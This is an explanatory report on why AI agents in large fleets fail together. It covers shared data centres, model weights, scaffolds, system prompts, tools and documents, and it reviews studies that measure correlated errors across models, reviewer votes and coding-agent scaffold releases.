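# Sources of correlated failure in AI agent fleets beyond shared model weights

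## Agent fleets and the layers their members share

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools, take in the results and choose a next step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process invoices, and they rarely run just one. A popular product may have thousands of copies, or instances, running at once, each with its own task and context (the text given to the model). A fleet is all the instances in use that share at least one component, whoever operates them.

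Correlated failure means that members of a fleet fail together more often than they would by chance. The best-known reason is that they run on the same weights, the learned numbers that are identical in every copy of a model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a deployed AI system as a combination of data, software, tools, memory and human oversight, in which a changed tool or an updated document collection can undermine a capable model. Agents often share these other parts too, and some are shared by agents that run on entirely different models.

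### One agent from the bottom up

An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. The bottom layer the agent relies on is a data centre, with its machines, cooling and network. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also counts power generation and grid connections as part of this layer. The provider, the company that hosts the model, keeps the weights loaded in the data centre. Other companies' software calls the model through the provider's interface, or API. The provider usually also runs a safety classifier, a separate model or filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs and blocks some of them.

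The next layer up is the scaffold, which many papers call a harness. It is the software around the model that builds its context, runs its tools and determines when the model stops. The scaffold starts each new task with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "offer store credit before a cash refund". It also has default settings, which apply unless someone changes them, for which model version to call, how often to retry and which actions need a person's approval. The agent reaches its tools through the scaffold, here the order database and a payment service. The tools return documents, such as the refund policy or a customer's email, whose text enters the context next to the instructions.

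The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, and it controls little of this. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes the usual division of control for a cloud-hosted agent. The cloud company runs the machines, the model provider controls the model, outside companies run many of the tools, and the application's owner supplies code and data. The table shows who can typically change each layer and who else the change affects.

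| Layer | Who controls it | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre, power, network | Cloud company and its suppliers | All customers at that site or in that region, sometimes several model providers |
| Model serving | Provider | All deployers that call the model through that provider |
| Weights | Model developer | Every instance of that model version, wherever it runs |
| Safety classifier | Usually the provider; some deployers add their own | All traffic under the same filtering policy |
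| Scaffold | Product company, open-source project or deployer | Every user of that product or framework |
| System prompt | Product company for one part, deployer for another | All users of the product, or one deployer's agents |
| Defaults | Whoever ships the scaffold | Everyone who has not changed them |
| Tools | Outside companies, volunteers or the deployer | Every agent connected to the tool, on any model |
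| Retrieved documents | Whoever writes or stores them | Every agent that reads them, on any model |

A deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own machines no longer depends on a provider's uptime, but it still has the same weights as everyone else who downloaded that model. At the other extreme, a large AI company may sell the model, classifier, scaffold and most of the system prompt as one product, so a single engineering team's mistake can enter at any of the four layers. The lower layers are also more concentrated than the variety of products suggests. Almost all the agents catalogued in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) use scaffolds built on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

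This division of control makes it hard for any one party to see the whole agent. The *Index* found agent-specific safety documents for only four products, and warned that documents about the model alone can give buyers false assurance. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act divides responsibility along similar lines, with separate duties for model providers, system providers and deployers, and a company that builds an agent on someone else's model has to rely on assurances from upstream. Even the lowest layer can make it hard for an operator to tell where a fault lies. In *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), a case study of one operator's agent system, changing the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent ran its code) changed a quality result, and a mismatch between environments could have been mistaken for a difference between agents.

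### Common cause and contagion

Two agents can fail on the same day through a common cause or through contagion. In a common-cause failure, one event or defect makes both fail, and neither affects the other. In contagion, one agent fails first and the failure spreads to the other through a message, a file or shared memory.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives invented examples of contagion and of failure caused by a shared base model. In the first, a manufacturing company's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory and a logistics agent books the trucks. Checking the number before it reached the purchasing agent would have stopped the error from spreading. In the second, five fraud-detection agents fine-tuned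 from the same base model all miss a new scheme because that model misclassifies a particular phrase. The error doesn't pass between the agents, so they would still miss the fraud if an operator cut every connection between them.

Contagion, unlike common-cause failure, depends on how the agents connect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted faults in the messages between agents. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of tasks, because the correct information could arrive by another path, while teams in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%.

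Failures that spread by contagion can look like failures with a common cause. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that two agents on the same model both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did, but its tests included pairs working in parallel and pairs in which one agent handed its work to the other. In a handoff, the first agent's failure gives the second bad input, so both can fail without sharing a weakness. Shared memory combines the two mechanisms. If one agent writes a wrong note and fifty others read it, the failure spreads from the writer by contagion, but the note is also a common cause of the readers' failures.

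An agent can be exposed to a fault without failing. It is exposed if there is a path by which the fault could affect it, but whether it fails depends on the task and on how it handles what it gets. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-support agent that looks up order histories through an API and falls back on generic advice when the API's usage limit cuts it off. Every agent that uses the API is exposed to the limit, but one asked about opening hours still answers correctly.

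Ezell and colleagues also separate system factors, which stay the same wherever the agent works (training, system prompt, scaffold), from contextual factors such as the task, the tools and the available information. Every deployment of the agent shares the faults in its system factors, and these can account for whole classes of incidents. Contextual faults look local, and an investigator may attribute them to chance in one deployment before learning that other agents were calling the same tool or reading the same page.

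### What a common cause does to the numbers

A standard identity in probability shows how a shared cause produces correlation. Let Fi be 1 if agent i fails on a given day and 0 if it does not, and let Z record whether some common cause is active that day. The covariance of Fi and Fj is zero if the two agents fail independently and positive if their failures tend to coincide. It splits into two parts:

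Cov(Fi, Fj) = E[Cov(Fi, Fj | Z)] + Cov(E[Fi | Z], E[Fj | Z])

E stands for an average, and the bar means "given". The first part is the average tendency to fail together that remains once we know whether the cause is active. It includes contagion and any common cause that Z leaves out. The second part measures how much the two agents' failure rates rise and fall together as the cause switches on and off. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, use the identity to point out that the agents can be correlated even when the first part is zero. Two agents that never communicate, and that fail independently of each other on any given day, ordinary or bad, will still tend to fail together over a year because they have the same bad days.

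Suppose a fleet has 1,000 agents and each independently fails on 1% of days. On an average day 10 agents fail, give or take about 3, and more than 30 would fail less than once in a million days. Now suppose there is also a common cause that has a 0.1% chance of occurring on any day and makes every agent fail when it does. Each agent's chance of failing on a given day rises from 1% to about 1.1%, and the average number of failures rises from 10 to about 11, so a manager who looks only at the average would hardly notice.

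The first part of the identity is zero here, so the covariance comes entirely from the second. Each agent's failure rate rises from 0.01 to 1 when the cause is active, which gives a covariance of 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.99², or about 0.00098. Dividing by the variance of a single agent's failures, about 0.0109, gives a pairwise correlation of about 0.09. This correlation is small, but a fleet of 1,000 has nearly half a million pairs, so it raises the standard deviation of the daily failure count from about 3 to about 31. Nearly all of that increase comes from the days when the whole fleet fails, which happen about once every 1,000 days, or a little less than three years.

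The example assumes that exposure always leads to failure. If the common cause instead gives each agent a 50% chance of failing, about 505 agents fail on a bad day and the correlation drops to about 0.024, roughly a quarter of its earlier value.

Reliability engineers have long dealt with this problem in backup pumps, valves and sensors. Their simplest measure is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. In the fleet above it is 0.1 out of about 1.1, or 9%, which is nearly the same as the correlation. The two will be close whenever a rare cause makes every component exposed to it fail. Common causes limit how much backups can help. If two components each fail 1% of the time, independently, both will fail together 0.01% of the time. With a beta of 10%, common causes alone make both fail 0.1% of the time, ten times as often, and adding a third or fourth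 component exposed to the same causes doesn't reduce that 0.1%. For the same reason, Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that share a model.

Engineers often have records of too few joint failures to estimate beta. The international standard IEC 61508 provides a checklist instead, which experts use to score a system's design and operation, and the scores map to a value of beta. In the simple beta model, a common cause makes every component fail at once. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that nuclear risk analysts mostly use alpha-factor or multiple-Greek-letter models, which give separate probabilities for the failure of two components, three components and so on. Agent fleets probably need separate probabilities too, since many faults will affect some agents but not others.

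### Fault domains and the structural epistemic cut

To guard against a single agent's mistakes, operators often have several agents vote before a risky action goes ahead. Computer engineers have long used similar votes among machines, but these offer less protection when machines fail together. Marc Brooker's *Quorum Availability*, an engineer's account of the arithmetic behind such systems at Amazon Web Services, points out that the usual formulas assume independent failures. Once failures correlate, he writes, "the correlation's cause is all that really matters". Designers therefore count data centres as well as machines. If nine machines are spread evenly over three data centres, a majority survives the loss of one data centre and one more machine.

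He and Yu extend this idea from machines to evidence. They define a fault domain as the set of reviewing agents that one upstream fault can reach. One of their test tasks is a proposal to delete a copy of a database. The copy is still serving three queries, but a stale monitoring feed shows zero. The stale feed's fault domain is every reviewer that consults it.

They use the fault domains to compute a "structural epistemic cut", the smallest number of faults whose domains together contain enough reviewers to approve the action. Suppose five agents review a deletion and any three approvals are enough. If each agent has its own source, it takes three faults to expose three reviewers, so the cut is 3. If one stale feed reaches three of the five, the cut is 1, because that single fault can lead to enough approvals for the deletion.

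Adding reviewers cannot raise the cut as long as three approvals remain enough, because any three reviewers who could approve the action before can still approve it, and the same faults can still mislead them. It can even lower the cut: if five reviewers with separate sources are joined by three others who all read one feed, the cut falls from 3 to 1. Raising the threshold does help. If four approvals out of five are required, the stale feed accounts for only three of them and a second fault has to supply the fourth, so the cut rises to 2. Moving one of the three exposed reviewers to a separate source has the same effect under the original three-approval rule.

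If different models read the same feed, one bad feed can still mislead them all. When that feed shows zero queries, three models from three companies have only one piece of evidence among them. In He and Yu's simulation of a two-out-of-three vote, reviewers that shared both a model and a corrupted source approved 97.3% of unsafe actions. Reviewers on three different models with the same corrupted source approved 96.8%. When the reviewers shared a model but had separate sources, only one of which was corrupted, they approved 6.7%. Larger panels did no better on a shared corrupted source. A single reviewer approved 96% of the unsafe actions, and panels of five and seven approved all of them. Brooker's arithmetic explains this result. A majority of many voters is more reliable than one voter only if each is more likely to be right than wrong, and a convincing false reading makes each more likely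 to be wrong.

All of this rests on theory and a simple simulation. The simulation uses stand-ins for language models as reviewers, each failing with a probability the researchers set in advance. Swapping models only changed a label, so the simulation could not reveal real differences between them. For example, one model might detect that a busy database has suddenly gone quiet and request a second reading, while another might not. He and Yu wrote 120 tasks for testing this on real models but report no results from them.

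The cut also depends on which faults the analyst lists. Under a rule that needs both approvals, two reviewers who query separate services appear to have a cut of 2, but the cut is 1 if both services read from one database. Finding more shared dependencies can lower the cut but never raise it. In the simulation, three reviewers on one model with separate sources did so well because the list left out faults in the model itself. Adding a flaw in that model to the list lowers their cut to 1 too.

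The cut also doesn't show how likely each fault is. Five error-prone reviewers with separate sources may approve more bad actions than five careful ones that share a very reliable feed. He and Yu offer the cut as a lower limit on the number of faults needed to produce an unsafe approval. That limit holds only if every wrong approval traces back to a listed fault and the map of dependencies is complete. Their earlier paper, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), uses error rates instead and reaches the compatible result that extra agents improve fault tolerance only when they measurably reduce the chance that many agents go wrong together.

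### Reach, simultaneity and visibility

Three questions apply to every layer: how far a fault in it reaches, how simultaneous its effects are, and how visible it is.

Reach is the share of the fleet exposed to the fault. In the example of 1,000 agents, it was 100%. Suppose the common cause is a provider outage, and the operator moves half the agents to a second provider with the same outage rate. If the two providers fail independently, a bad day now stops about half the fleet, and the whole fleet goes down about once in a million days. Bad days come about twice as often, so the average stays at 11 failures a day. Splitting the fleet therefore protects only against the worst day, and only at the layer that the operator splits, since agents at both providers may still call the same payment service.

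When agents fail simultaneously, operators may have no time to react. An outage stops every exposed agent within moments, but a faulty software package may reach each instance only when it next restarts, and a flaw from training can have no effect until a certain kind of task comes up. If a fault brought down the 1,000 agents evenly over 30 days, the operator would see about 33 extra failures a day on top of the usual 10, and could step in while most of the fleet still worked.

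Some failures are hard to see. An agent that cannot reach its model returns an error, but one that has read an outdated document returns a normal-looking answer. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. No single component appears to have failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a message-fault experiment in which 21% of failures gave no immediate signal. Comparing agents with one another can catch such errors, but it works worst when all of them share the fault. In He and Yu's simulated votes, reviewers with separate sources disagreed in about 91% of cases when one source was corrupted, while reviewers who all had the corrupted source disagreed in only 26%.

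## How strongly agents with the same weights fail together

Copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, but agents on different models also fail together on many of the same tasks, so shared weights don't explain all of the overlap. The effect of sharing weights is how much more often copies of one model fail together than agents on different models do. This difference is the baseline for judging the other shared layers.

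### Swapping the model in a pair of agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* measured this difference in an experiment with hypotheses, sample sizes and a main test registered in advance. The researchers ran 18,000 missions in which agent A did a retail or financial task and then handed over to agent B. The tasks included applying a refund policy, checking transaction limits and screening against a watchlist. Ordinary code scored each agent, so no AI judge could add errors. Agent A always ran on Mistral Small. Agent B ran on Mistral Small, Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B or Google's Gemma 3 12B, with 6,000 missions for each.

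| Agent B's model | Both failed | Expected if independent | B failed when A failed | B failed when A succeeded | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same as A) | 36.3% | 14.6% | 92% | 1% | 6.66 |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 38.2% | 19.9% | 97% | 21% | 4.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different company) | 33.1% | 14.0% | 87% | 6% | 4.67 |

When both agents ran on Mistral Small, agent A failed 39.4% of missions and agent B failed 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, the agents would have failed together on 14.6% of missions. They failed together on 36.3%, so agent B rarely failed a mission that agent A completed.

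The log odds ratio compares the odds that B fails when A has failed with the odds that B fails when A has succeeded. For the same-model pairs, those odds were 2,177 to 189 and 52 to 3,582. Their ratio is nearly 800, and its natural logarithm is about 6.7. If the agents failed independently, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

Giving B a different model cut the odds ratio by a factor of six or seven. Using a model from a different company made no reliable further difference, since the gap between 4.88 and 4.67 is within sampling error. However, the experiment included only one substitute from each company, so it is weak evidence about companies in general. The swap also changed B's capability, as Ministral 8B failed 50.8% of its missions, far more than the other two models.

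The apparent size of the swap's effect depends on the measure. After seeing the data, the researchers decided to lead with the log odds ratio because it is less sensitive to differences in how often the two agents fail. On the measure they had registered, which for yes-or-no outcomes is twice the covariance, replacing Mistral Small with Gemma lowered the association by only about 12%.

### Why raw co-failure overstates the effect of the weights

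Task difficulty alone could produce numbers like these. Suppose 40% of missions are hard and any agent has a 95% chance of failing them, while the rest are easy and any agent has a 2% chance of failing them. Two agents with nothing in common except their missions would each fail about 39% of missions and would both fail on 36%, which is almost exactly what the experiment found for two copies of Mistral Small.

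The covariance identity from the previous section shows what the weights add. Let pm(t) be the probability that model m fails on task t. If two agents work on the same task and nothing else connects them, their failures are independent once the task is known, and the covariance across all tasks is:

Same model: Var[pm(t)]

Different models m and n: Cov[pm(t), pn(t)]

A task that is hard for every model raises the chance that two agents fail together, whether or not they share weights. A task that is hard only for model m raises that chance much more for two agents that both run m than for a pair in which one runs a different model. The extra joint failure from sharing weights therefore comes from weaknesses that the two models do not have in common.

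Repeated runs of a single agent give a rough idea of the first quantity. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and had mixed results on the other 35. The reported variances imply a correlation of about 0.66 between two runs on the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for several models, ranging from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval and reasoning. Agents with identical weights can thus get different results on the same task, and how often they do depends heavily on the model and the kind of task. Because each correlation comes from a single model, it mixes general task difficulty with weaknesses peculiar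 to that model.

Task difficulty also complicates the prediction of agent failures. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor can score well on a mixed set of tasks by recognising the hard ones, even if it cannot tell a failed run from a successful run of the same task. To account for task difficulty when comparing two models, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) proposes estimating each task's difficulty from the failure rate of all the other models, then checking whether the two fail together more often than expected at that difficulty. Joint failures on easy tasks are the strongest evidence of dependence, because both models would be expected to succeed.

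Some of the overlap in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* may also come from contagion through the handoff. The researchers ran two smaller sets of tests without a handoff, one with two agents working in parallel and one with three agents whose results went to a vote. The log odds ratios were about 5 for same-model pairs and about 3 for pairs with models from different companies. Both figures are more than 1.4 below their counterparts in the main experiment, as expected if the handoff strengthened the association regardless of the models. The lowest log odds ratio in these tests was 2.92, for two agents working in parallel on models from different companies, which means the odds that one agent failed were still about 18 times as high when the other had failed.

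That remainder can come from difficulty or anything else the researchers held constant, but not from shared weights or a handoff. All the agents had the same rules and scoring code. The researchers cut every prompt at 3,200 characters and every answer at 160 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), so any model would have failed a mission that needed a longer answer. Such settings can have a large effect. In a side experiment, a Meta model used as agent A returned empty answers on 1,352 of 2,000 missions under the fixed token and reasoning settings. The researchers excluded those missions from the analysis, so the reported correlation doesn't include these failures.

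The drop in association after a swap is probably a real effect of changing the model, although the models differed in ability as well as weights. In the voting tests, two of the three agents always ran on Mistral Small, and only the third agent's model was swapped. If something else had changed between conditions, such as the mix of tasks or the load on the provider, the association between those two agents should have changed too. It did not change detectably in any of 15 comparisons.

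### Wrong answers across hundreds of models

An experiment with three small models cannot show how similar models are in general. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mostly using published answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair, they counted how often both models picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

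Kim and colleagues then used regressions to see which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where the architecture was often secret, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, with predicted agreement rising by about 13.6 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some pairs were alike for no known reason. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced a link between them.

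Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for people who oversee AI systems, cites the 60% figure as evidence that using different providers is not enough to prevent correlated failure. The figure is less direct evidence than it seems, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and so does not measure how often they fail together. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in question difficulty or for some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

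Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with difficulty included. They used a standard model from educational testing:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(ai × θj + di)

θj is the model's ability, di is how easy the question is, ai is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. When Jo and colleagues treated all questions as equally easy, most pairs of models looked strongly correlated. Letting di vary removed most of the excess correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

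This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that fall into it will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fitting the statistical model to OpenAI's models alone, which then appeared almost unrelated. Correlation among them reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, because some of those could answer questions that OpenAI's models all missed. On the more varied Hugging Face data, the models fell into groups that matched their families and contributors better than their strengths in particular subjects, so some of the similarity there does seem to come from shared origins.

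Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting wrong answers. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models were to make the same mistake on each question. The remaining agreement averaged about 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the least alike, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible. The correction does not account for the tendency of all models to miss the same hard questions, so question difficulty may explain part of the remaining agreement.

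Sharing a developer also seems to increase correlated failure only modestly among newer models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. The average correlation on a mixture of benchmarks was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. Pairwise correlations can therefore understate the risk that a whole fleet fails at once, even when its agents run on different models.

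### Forecasts and judgments from rival companies

Models from competing companies also make similar errors when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro by asking each for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Spiro estimates that combining three such models is equivalent to combining only about 1.3 independent ones.

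The models may have learned some of the answers in training, because Spiro tested them in 2025 on questions that had already been resolved, some as early as 2019. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked, those that all three models got right with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. This check would miss a question whose answer only one or two of the models had seen.

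The way Spiro calculated the errors is a bigger problem. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so all three models' errors include the same outcome. If half the questions resolved "yes" and each forecaster picked a number between 0 and 1 at random, the forecasts would be unrelated, yet their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The real models did much better than random guessing, but correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 are not in themselves evidence of shared reasoning.

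Forecasts made before the event avoid the leakage problem. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models predicted 104 football matches in advance, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94. Averaging the seven forecasts barely improved on a typical single model. But these are correlations between forecasts, and good forecasters with the same information should agree. Other work suggests that mixing models can still help. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best way to allocate five forecasts per Metaculus question was to divide them among four models. One of them, Grok 4, was included mainly because its forecasts differed from the rest.

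Tests of AI judges provide stronger evidence that rival models share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for difficulty, measured by how weaker open-weight models did on the same examples, hardly changed the average correlation among the strong models.

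This result seems to conflict with the reanalysis by Jo and colleagues, possibly because the two studies used different models to estimate difficulty. Jo and colleagues used all the models they were studying, which can hide a blind spot those models share. Hossain and colleagues used much weaker models, which may not reveal what is hard for a strong one. The errors of their strong and weak judges were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Some of the strong judges' joint errors could also be mistakes in the reference labels, since any judge accurate enough to disagree with a wrong label would be counted as wrong.

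### What sharing the weights adds

The tests that come closest to isolating the effect of shared weights compare same-model pairs with different-model pairs on similar tasks, without a handoff between agents. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports voting tests in which, when at least one of two agents failed, both failed 83% of the time if they used the same model and about 64% of the time if their models came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random seed used in training. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In both studies, same-model pairs failed together noticeably more, but different-model pairs still had more than half as much overlap in their failures.

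Giving the same model a different prompt can reduce correlated errors as much as switching to a different model. Hossain and colleagues' main panel used each of five open-weight models as a judge twice, once to pick the better answer directly and once to rate both answers before picking. On one dataset, a single model's errors under the two prompts were slightly less correlated than the errors of different models. On another dataset, they were more correlated, by 0.19. The degree to which judges with identical weights fail together can therefore vary, even when they do the same job.

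Sharing weights matters most when many agents make the same decision about the same case. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each used a model to rank the same pool of job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If all the firms use one model, the same quarter of applicants gets every interview and the other 75% get none. With 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got none, whereas 20 random rankings would leave out about 0.3%. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible model would reject, just as different models may all fail a hard task. Exclusion was only somewhat more common when the different models came from the same company than when they were chosen at random.

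All these comparisons subtract whatever the models have in common, including flaws they learned from the same material. If every developer trained on the same mistaken web pages, every model has the mistake, so swapping models will not remove it and the resulting failures will look like task difficulty. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar architecture as possible reasons for correlated errors, but does not try to separate them. The measured effect of sharing weights therefore includes only the correlated failures that an operator can avoid by choosing another existing model, which may be much fewer than those that originate in training.

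To separate the effect of shared weights from that of ability, an experiment would need two different models that fail equally often. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* says it did not test such a pair. To separate the effect of weights from that of the scaffold, the software around the model, the experiment would also need to run each model under more than one scaffold. If every agent uses the same scaffold, a fault in it looks like task difficulty.

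## Shared scaffolds and system prompts

A scaffold runs the same steps on every turn of every task, so a defect in one step can affect every agent on that version, whichever model each agent calls. Many of these defects don't cause a crash, but they make the agent's work worse because the model receives the wrong text or its tool calls have no effect. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that users who notice a decline after a scaffold update usually blame the model.

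### One turn of the loop

A coding agent's scaffold starts each turn by assembling the model's context from the system prompt, tool descriptions, task and history. If a tool's description is missing, the model cannot call that tool. Version 0.0.11 of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent from Alibaba, had a bug of this sort that severely restricted the available tools.

The scaffold then sends the context to the model, along with sampling settings such as how much randomness to allow in word choice. A bad default for these settings can affect most users. Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe a five-line correction to Qwen Code's default sampling settings and think the change may have improved the model's reasoning.

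The scaffold has to find any tool call in the model's reply and turn it into a command. A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that it displayed the text of a patch instead of applying it. A bug like this leaves the file unchanged even if the patch is correct. The bug is one of 3,864 in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI that Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*.

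Next, the scaffold runs the command, and its choice of environment and time limit can cause failures. For example, mini-swe-agent stops any command after 30 seconds by default, so an agent that uses it has to run a slow test suite in the background. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious problem when they ran three models under three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The grading program used one copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, but two of the scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, put a different copy on the agent's path, the list of folders where a computer looks for programs. Some agents rebuilt a native module, which is compiled for a particular copy of Node, and the grading program then crashed on it.

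This mismatch caused 13 trials to fail: seven with the model Kimi K3, four with GLM-5.3 and two with Inkling. All 3,852 runs under the two scaffolds had the mismatch, but it caused failures only in the few where an agent rebuilt such a module. A company whose servers run a different version of Node from its agents could have the same problem, and changing the model would not fix it.

As the history grows, the scaffold has to shorten it to fit the model's context limit. An early version of Qwen Code had a bug in this step that let the history grow indefinitely. Finally, the scaffold ends the loop when the model gives its answer or the agent reaches a limit on turns or time. If the limit is too low, every agent will abandon long tasks at the same point.

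Zhang and colleagues found that 37.6% of the bugs they collected affected tool calls and another 25% affected command execution. These are shares of closed bug reports with duplicates removed, so a bug that stopped thousands of agents counts the same as one that affected a single laptop. The researchers generally did not count a model's wrong answers as bugs, so their figures can't show whether scaffolds or models cause more failures.

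### The same scaffold under different models

Any failures caused by a scaffold should appear under more than one model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, under three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 command-line tasks. The scaffolds had nearly identical system prompts and 15 minutes per task, but each kept its own tools, method of loading files into the context and rules for retrying. The table shows how the unsuccessful runs ended.

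| Scaffold | Model | Stopped without solving | Accepted a wrong solution | Out of time | Out of turns | Hang or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen | 20 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Goose | MiniMax | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| OpenCode | Qwen | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax | 16 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenHands-SDK | Qwen | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| OpenHands-SDK | MiniMax | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

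OpenHands-SDK has the most distinctive failure pattern. Under both models, its agents rarely stopped without a solution. They sometimes accepted a plausible but wrong one, which never happened under the other two scaffolds. Goose and OpenCode are harder to tell apart. Stopping without a solution was the most common failure under both, although Vats and Golev describe Goose as stopping when stuck and OpenCode as running out of time. Agents on Goose also ran out of turns eight times with MiniMax and only once with Qwen, so that part of the pattern depended on the model. OpenCode had no turn limit in the test, so its agents could not fail this way.

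The choice of scaffold changed how agents failed more than how often they failed. Solve rates ranged from 38% to 50%. For a given model, the scaffolds differed by at most 8 percentage points, and with only 50 tasks, most of that difference could be chance. Token use varied far more: OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models. If an update to a popular scaffold raised token use by even a fraction of that, many of its users would hit their spending or usage limits at around the same time, even if their agents still solved as many tasks.

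Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, also found that changing the scaffold can replace one kind of failure with another. They tested five models on 570 interactive tasks, such as checking a duplicate charge before refunding it. Each model ran under a scaffold associated with its own family and under a shared one called Inspect. On tasks that required a single action, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of cases under its own scaffold, ZCode, and in 29% under Inspect. But its failures to act at all rose from 1% under ZCode to 37% under Inspect, so the overall failure rate hardly changed. A fleet of refund agents built on GLM-5.2 might therefore tend to pay out too soon under ZCode and leave customers waiting under Inspect.

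Two scaffolds can also have similar success rates but fail on different tasks. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-Flash under two scaffolds, and it succeeded 62% of the time with Qwen Code and 59% with Inspect. They counted a task as a success if at least two of three attempts succeeded, and the two scaffolds gave different results on 134 of the 570 tasks. Some of these differences are due to chance, but they suggest that agents with the same weights may fail together less often under different scaffolds.

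These averages don't show how often two different models fail the same task because they share a scaffold. Dan and colleagues have released all 5,778 runs from their comparison, so someone could calculate this.

### Thirty-five releases with the model held fixed

Comparing separate products cannot isolate the effect of a single change because the products differ in too many ways. Ben Sghaier and colleagues instead followed one scaffold over time, testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, from version 0.0.10 to version 0.10.3. They used 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The sample had 20 easy, 25 medium and 5 hard tasks, roughly matching the mix of difficulty in the full collection. Each release attempted each task twice, with a ten-minute limit, for 3,500 runs in total. The researchers hosted the model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server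 so that it could not change between releases.

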